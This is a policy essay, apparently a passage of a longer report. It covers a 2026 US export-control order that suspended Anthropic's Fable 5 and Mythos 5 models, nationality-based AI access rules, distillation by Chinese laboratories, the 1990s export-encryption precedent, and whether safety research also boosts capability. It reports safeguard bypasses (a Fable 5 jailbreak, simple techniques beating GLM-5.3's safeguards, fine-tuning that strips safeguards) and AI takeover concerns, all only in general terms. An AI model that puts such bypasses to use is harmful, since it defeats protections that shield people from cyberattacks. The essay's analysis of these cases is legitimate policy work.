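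The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials warned Anthropic of the flaw and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic calls the dispute a misunderstanding and says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

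At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no licence, so it switched both models off for all customers and kept its older models running.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the order, but only for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

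| | Letter of 12 June as written | In practice until 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American subscriber to Fable 5 | Allowed | No access | No access |
| French subscriber to Fable 5 | Barred | No access | No access |
| Anthropic engineer on a US work visa | Barred from both models | No access | Mythos 5 only |
| Listed American power company using Mythos 5 | Allowed, except for foreign staff | No access | Access, including foreign staff |

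Anthropic described the people affected as foreign nationals, but the legal category was narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and that the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. The letter therefore did not cover permanent residents, and neither do the ordinary deemed-export rules.

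### Using export law on a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

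According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second concern a factual basis. But it is hard to see why a risk from Chinese military intelligence would justify requiring a licence for someone with no connection to it, such as a dentist in Lyon. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the regulation that way.

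It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export, since a subscriber never receives the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

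The government could reply that access amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to source code. The analogy is fair but not conclusive, because a specific exemption for object code doesn't show that the law exempts everything else that people can reverse-engineer.

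Another theory treats the model's answers as the controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers this theory arguable. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify, but an answer about cooking would not. The theory therefore justifies blocking dangerous answers, but it justifies blocking all access only if the developer's filters can't be trusted to catch them. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but that much depended on whether the filters could be trusted, which was disputed.

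No court settled whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been asking some users for identity documents since April, but it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A network address also would not distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American at the next desk.

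Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose a software firm in Ohio has built Fable 5 into a tool that its whole staff uses. Anthropic sees requests from one customer and can't tell which came from an Indian programmer on a work visa. Some requests come from automated agents working for several people at once. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export, so each firm would have had to find every connection to the models and sort its own staff by nationality. American export law can penalise a company even for an unlicensed export made by honest mistake, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to guess users' nationalities.

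Sorting customers by nationality is possible with enough preparation. Amazon has for years run GovCloud, a separate cloud service for customers who handle export-controlled data, and requires account holders to be "US persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. But GovCloud serves organisations that expect the paperwork. The provider of a consumer chatbot could do the same only by asking every user, including Americans, for proof of citizenship or residency, so even the people a nationality rule favours would lose some privacy.

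### The danger and the remedy

The government said it feared that attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could think a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" usable was not serious, according to a CNN report on the website of the television station KEYT.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a Chinese hacker could already have got the same help from a Chinese model.

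Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but others support its account. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had seen the research, found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a response. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The finding looks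 narrow unless the government publishes evidence of something worse.

Even if the finding had been as serious as Sacks believed, nationality was a poor way to deal with it. Safeguards that fail for a French user also fail for an American. As written, the letter left a criminal in Texas free to exploit the bypass while cutting off the people protecting a hospital in Marseille. It changed little for people in China and Russia, because Anthropic's rules already barred them. Apart from Chinese and Russian citizens living elsewhere, it newly excluded mostly people in countries Anthropic had chosen to serve.

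The reason also applied to only one of the two models. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* might explain why the order covered both. It described a fear that China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation had done so or how.

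The dispute ended after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for everyone. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that this blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which affects programmers everywhere. Lutnick attached further conditions, none of which requires Anthropic to check users' nationality. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

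### The best defence of the order

Christakis offers the most persuasive explanation for the order's reference to foreigners. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans, but no law clearly allowed them to compel this. The US government cannot recall AI software as it can recall a drug. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it. Export control was available immediately, but it applies only to foreigners. On this reading, the order referred to foreigners because officials had to use export control, and they had wanted the shutdown for everyone from the start.

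This explanation makes the order look less irrational but raises a legal problem. If officials used a power over exports to stop Americans from using an American product at home, they achieved a result that Congress had never authorised. The Federation of American Scientists explains that Trump had also signed an executive order ten days earlier that set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

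A second defence is that the order gave officials time to assess the bypass. On the Friday evening, they could not be sure that it was narrow. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a broad failure of Fable 5's safeguards could have done great damage over a weekend. Most customers lost a model that was three days old and could go back to the previous one. I think these reasons would justify a pause of a few days, even if the alarm later proved false. A pause of more than two weeks is harder to justify, especially for Mythos 5, which defenders use to find flaws before attackers do. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Stamos that urged the administration to reverse the order (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

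Defenders of the order can also argue that the most dangerous attackers are foreign. An American who misuses a model risks prison, while a hacker working for Chinese or Russian intelligence from China or Russia has little to fear from the FBI. That difference is real, but it depends on which government protects the attacker, not simply on being foreign, since Canadians and Japanese can be extradited. And if a Chinese organisation did obtain Mythos, it had already got past a system that admitted only invited partners, so it could probably have used an American's account too.

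The order's selectiveness is hard to reconcile with any of these defences. It did not restrict OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of spite, but that suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss if the order had rested on a public standard that applied to every developer.

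### Reactions abroad

French politicians at both ends of the spectrum treated the order as a warning. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman called the episode further evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners. A former American official called it "absurd" that the United States allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China while it barred Canadians inside America from using a chatbot.

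Christakis, who teaches in Grenoble, shares much of the criticism but rejects the popular claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He also thinks Europe would be wrong to do without the models, because its banks and hospitals need the best tools for finding their own weaknesses. He still objects to the procedure, because one government withdrew a tool from the whole world on undisclosed evidence and without notifying its allies.

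Any official Chinese response attracted little notice abroad. China had little to lose from the order because Anthropic already refused to serve its residents, and it may even have gained, since foreign companies worried about losing their AI overnight can download Chinese open-weight models that the US government cannot switch off. An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) warned that sweeping controls could push innovation offshore "while China advances". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the order undercut the government's programme to promote exports of American AI (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

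### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners approved by the government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to do this. OpenAI expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this arrangement was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

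The government had now switched both companies to lists of approved organisations, which are a form of verified-role access. These lists address the danger better than a nationality rule does, because they can admit a foreign engineer at an American power company and exclude an American who doesn't need the tool. They still favour Americans if the government approves mainly American organisations. Anthropic's first cleared partners were all American, and on 30 June the company was still discussing access for its international partners.

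OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### What has replaced the letter

As of early December 2026, no published rule or law appears to have replaced such letters. The White House finished its framework for reviewing new models in August but did not release it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Because the framework is secret, foreign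 customers can't use it to tell whether the next model will be available abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on remote access in November, but it covers chips and servers, not finished models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use advanced chips may need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This is an ownership rule much like Anthropic's. It would not apply to a French bank because one of its programmers was Chinese, whereas the June order would have covered both the programmer and the bank.

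The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress at the end of June, would provide the authority that Lutnick's critics say he lacked. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes two other congressional proposals, one requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and one requiring them to report serious incidents. As described, neither would determine when the government may cut off foreigners' access. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers.

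Until Congress acts, the government can do the same thing again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed the June letter before it went out and that their review was not required.

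## Whether withheld knowledge stays withheld

An order like Lutnick's protects the United States only if it leaves a rival worse off. The fourth premise of the argument for refusing a rival's users is a similar assumption, that refusal slows the rival state enough to matter. Refusal might stop a rival from getting an ability, delay the rival, or make the ability more expensive to get, and each effect would need different evidence.

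One confirmed case of an excluded firm using a model proves that the rule has not stopped all access. It is harder to prove that access rules delay Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and so would probably trail American ones even if Anthropic sold to everyone. Measuring the delay would require knowing how large the gap between the two countries' models would be without the rules. A black-market price above the official one, or large numbers of accounts lost to bans, would be signs that the rules make access more expensive.

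Higher costs don't deter everyone equally. Alibaba can lose thousands of accounts and carry on, but a cancer researcher in Shanghai may give up after losing one. A rule that can be evaded therefore works best against people with little money and little reason to persist, most of whom are harmless.

### Chinese firms' use of Claude

Anthropic's rules have not stopped access. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) described reports that ByteDance and Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, had used Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes companies of this kind, and it responded by trying harder to detect such use. A ByteDance programmer who uses Claude to fix an app makes the company somewhat more productive, whereas distillation could give it a competing model.

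In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had high confidence in these attributions and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

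Anthropic later reported a larger case in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and exceeded the total for the other three firms in about six weeks. The ownership rule was by then more than seven months old. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had no comment in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

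Moonshot did reply when it came under suspicion again in July. Its new model, Kimi K3, was so good that rumours of distillation spread within days. Huang Zhenxin, the company's head of enterprise business, denied them on 21 July and credited original changes to the model's architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, then accused Moonshot of building a special platform for distilling American models and of copying Claude Fable 5 (The News International, 2026, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*).

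Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5. But 1 July was the day Fable 5 returned after the government's shutdown, and it had also been available for three days in June. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

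Others also doubted the White House's account. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the charge. China's government first responded directly on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, because it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none of them.

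Anthropic is well placed to count suspicious exchanges on its own servers, though nobody outside the company has published a check of its figures. It can't judge nearly as well how much those exchanges improved a competitor's model, but it still argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took. The ministry cites the same progress as a sign of Chinese innovation.

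Anthropic also argues that distillation makes export controls on chips look weaker than they are. If Chinese laboratories advance by copying, their success doesn't show that they can manage without American chips, and copying on this scale needs chips as well. This is a reasonable defence of chip controls, but it also implies that the access rules failed to keep the same laboratories away from Claude.

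### The gap between open and closed models

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the gap between open-weight models and the leading closed models is a rough guide to how far China trails. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown because no better open model has appeared since.

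Other organisations find somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI collects its measurements of general ability and hacking skill in *Open-weight models*. Government testers have also measured the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the American centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, did so in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai makes GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

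| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. All these comparisons also leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released.

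If Anthropic's ownership rule had greatly slowed its competitors, the gap should have widened after September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. These trends make a large effect less plausible, but they don't isolate the effect of access rules, because chip supplies, research and distillation also changed in the same period.

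### What a few months are worth

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Open models trailed by about 4.4 months, which means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model can usually finish a job that takes a person 12 hours, the best open one can usually finish a job that takes about seven.

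Whether that matters depends partly on whether a lead grows. Amodei's case for a democratic lead relies on AI helping to build better AI, so that being months ahead could mean staying ahead. So far the public record shows no such growth. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. A supporter of Amodei's view can reply that the lead will start to grow only when AI does most of the research, and that the models that matter are the unreleased ones. Both points are plausible, but the second makes public access rules less important, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use.

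Withholding has had a clearer benefit in computer security. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that restricting Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. Defenders used that time to find the more than 10,000 flaws that Project Glasswing reported. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

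The head start may have lasted longer than Anthropic suggests. Epoch AI places GLM-5.3, an open model released in August, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. That means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview.

Only part of the defenders' head start comes from the access rule, because attackers would need time to build an equally good model anyway. In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals use, and defenders with early access repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, defenders have repaired 500 flaws and 500 are still open. But if attackers would have needed four months without the rule, the rule gave defenders only one extra month, enough to repair 100 of those 500 flaws.

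Defenders also have to install their fixes, and a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Attackers who wait for an open model may pay less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far.

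The opposing view is that refusal helps the rival by sending it customers. Alex Lo, a columnist at the *South China Morning Post*, made this case during the June shutdown in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (2026). He noted that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had cut their Hong Kong staff off from Claude because they read Anthropic's terms strictly. He expected most foreigners in that position to switch to "good enough" Chinese models at a fraction of the price. In August, a group of American senators told the administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that its unpredictable approach increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

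Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that restriction can make misuse harder to detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who lose access to a monitored service move to foreign suppliers, informal resellers or models on their own machines. An American developer that serves a suspicious customer can at least see what the customer asks. Gomes thinks governments could keep more users on monitored services by offering a legitimate alternative, such as subsidised cloud access, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave.

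It is hard to tell how much of the switching comes from restrictions, because Chinese models also attract people who have full access to American ones. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut them off from Chinese open models, and Anthropic's regional rules had presumably given few of them a reason to switch. Price is one explanation, since Mozilla found an open model two points behind Fable 5 on a common index at 30 per cent of the price. Control is another, and the June shutdown made its importance obvious.

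Both views can be correct about the same rule, which might delay a Chinese hacking unit by two months while giving Chinese laboratories paying customers in Hong Kong for years. I think withholding is easiest to justify when it is brief, covers one dangerous ability, and gives defenders time that they actually use. A permanent ban on everyone in a region is harder to justify because it has no end and also excludes people who maintain software used worldwide.

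### Why a published model can't check a passport

An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, where the developer can't see who is asking, block an answer or close an account. AISI notes that publishing the weights removes these options permanently. The developer could train the model to refuse anyone who says they are Russian, but a Russian user could leave that out. Users can also retrain the model. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

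A developer can still write an identity rule into the licence. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the models from people and companies based in the European Union. But a licence works only if someone finds out about a violation and can take the violator to court. Meta's terms also banned military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an earlier Llama model anyway.

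Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for almost anything. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their strongest hacking models.

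An open-weight developer that wants a lasting limit has to change what the model can do, which limits every user. Moonshot tried this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026.

Leaving out such material is unlikely to remove all of a model's hacking ability, because finding a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as writing a good program. A skilled attacker could also train the model on the missing material. Moonshot's choice still treated everyone alike, since hospital security teams and criminals lost the same amount of help whether they were in Boston or Chengdu.

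A Lawfare article argues for giving up on denial altogether. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. Preparing makes sense even if denial works for a while, because the delay helps only those who use it to prepare. But the advice applies better to hacking than to biological weapons, because an update can repair a computer system's weak points but not a population's vulnerability to disease.

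### China's own restrictions

If Anthropic began selling Claude in Shanghai, the Chinese government would probably block it. China's rules on AI content, in force since August 2023, let the authorities take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply. *Nikkei Asia* reported in February 2023 that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. In August 2026 Beijing acted against domestic services that relay foreign models.

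China also restricts what leaves the country. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the technologies that need an export licence. But it has mostly let its AI laboratories publish their models' weights, while keeping foreign chatbots from its own public. In the United States, the leading companies keep their best weights secret, but Americans may download Chinese models.

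Because of these restrictions, the cancer researcher in Shanghai could not count on lawful access to Claude even if Anthropic wanted her as a customer. Anthropic is therefore not solely responsible for her loss, and it can't take full credit for any delay to Chinese users. China's conduct also makes its complaint about American "hegemonic behavior" less persuasive, but it doesn't justify the American rules, because a government that keeps a useful tool from its people gives outsiders no new reason to do the same.

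### Export-grade encryption

The United States has tried before to give foreigners a weaker version of a technology, and that version eventually endangered Americans. In the 1990s American law treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Companies could easily export web software only if they limited its secret keys to 40 bits, while the domestic version used 128. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying the possibilities on spare computers.

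The rules also limited the public keys that websites used to set up a secure connection. With RSA, the most common method, export software could use keys of at most 512 bits, when 1,024 bits was already common in domestic software. An attacker breaks an RSA key by splitting a very large number into its prime factors, which becomes much harder as the number grows.

US export restrictions did not keep strong encryption from other countries for long. In 1999, a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many of them with strong encryption. Foreign customers could buy good security elsewhere, and American companies complained that they were losing business. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

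But the weak modes stayed in the software. American web servers in the 1990s supported both strong and weak keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators left the weak keys enabled after 2000. Fifteen years later, two teams showed that an attacker between a browser and a website could downgrade their connection to the weak mode, even though both supported strong encryption.

Benjamin Beurdouche and colleagues described the first attack, FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). It exploited bugs in widely used software, including Apple's, that made browsers accept a 512-bit RSA key they had not asked for. By then an attacker could break such a key with about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan in March 2015 found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including servers for the White House,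 the FBI and the National Security Agency.

David Adrian and colleagues described the second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself and targeted a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie-Hellman, for which the export limit was also 512 bits. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4 per cent were vulnerable. Most of those used the same 512-bit number, so after one week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection to those sites in about a minute.

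AI access rules differ from the encryption rules in an important way. The weak mode endangered Americans because their own software included it for communicating with foreigners. When Anthropic refuses a customer in Moscow, the model that a customer in Ohio uses doesn't change, and Anthropic could drop the rule in a day without leaving anything behind on millions of servers. Strong encryption was also much easier to reproduce, because a good programmer could write it from published mathematics. A frontier model takes vast numbers of chips, so denying access might work for longer with AI.

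Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, and the American government's main fear was losing the ability to read foreigners' messages. A model that writes attacks can hurt third parties, so a government has a better reason for restricting such a model than it had for weakening a web browser.

The precedent fits a rule that would give foreigners a worse model better than it fits one that would give them none. Suppose Washington let developers sell abroad only a version that was poor at finding security flaws. Programmers in Berlin and Bangalore would use it to check free software that American banks also run, and the flaws it missed would remain in the banks' systems too. A developer would come even closer to repeating the mistake if it put the strong and weak versions into one model and switched between them according to the user's apparent nationality. An attacker who could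 make an American customer look foreign could then weaken that customer's protection, much as FREAK did.

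## Which safety research also makes AI more capable

Laboratories in rival states could tell each other how to make AI safer without giving access to their models. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether the knowledge would also make the models more powerful. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks knowledge of how to make AI safer is at least partly separate from knowledge of how to make it more powerful.

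### Hinton's claim

In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton said that the techniques for training a benevolent AI, one that doesn't want to take control from people, "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter" (China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025)). He suggested that states might withhold what makes AI more intelligent but should be willing to share what makes it good (Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*).

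In Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton argued that no country wants AI to take over, so a country that found a way to prevent it would gladly tell the others. He proposed that each country do its own research and share only the results. But China Daily reported that he did not expect countries to always work together against dangerous uses of AI. Earlier that month, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he had called any American and Chinese collaboration on training AI not to want to take over "a good start".

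Hinton uses "benevolence" to mean caring about people rather than obeying them. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he compares a future AI to a mother and humanity to her baby. The mother is much cleverer and stronger than the baby, and she looks after it because she cares about it.

In 2026 Hinton put more emphasis on how little of this research exists. He said in an American television interview, translated in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), that it was probably possible to make AI care about people, but that hardly anyone was studying how. So his claim that the techniques are separate is mostly a prediction about methods nobody has invented yet. The best-known existing safety method is a reason not to assume he is right.

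### How one training method did both

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. If someone asks such a model how to treat a burn, it may reply with five more questions about burns, because many web pages are lists of questions. It may also invent facts or insult the user, because web pages also contain falsehoods and insults.

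Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and improved GPT-3, the company's main model at the time, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.
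3. GPT-3 answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

If the reward model in step 2 gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance, and a three-point lead means 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

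The method made the model both safer and more useful because one score covered both qualities. People prefer answers that do what they asked and are true and polite. They liked the answers of a small model trained this way better than those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, the model made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it got worse at some standard tests, such as translating from French, until the researchers mixed ordinary text back into the training.

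Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably taught GPT-3 few new facts. It mostly made the model use abilities it already had, and it took less than 2 per cent of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, which turned language models into a mass product.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives RLHF as its example of a capability externality, a side effect of safety research that makes a system more powerful. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the research had done little to speed up AI because companies would soon have found something similar anyway. By the same reasoning, sharing a finding with a rival gives it little advantage if it would soon have made the same discovery itself.

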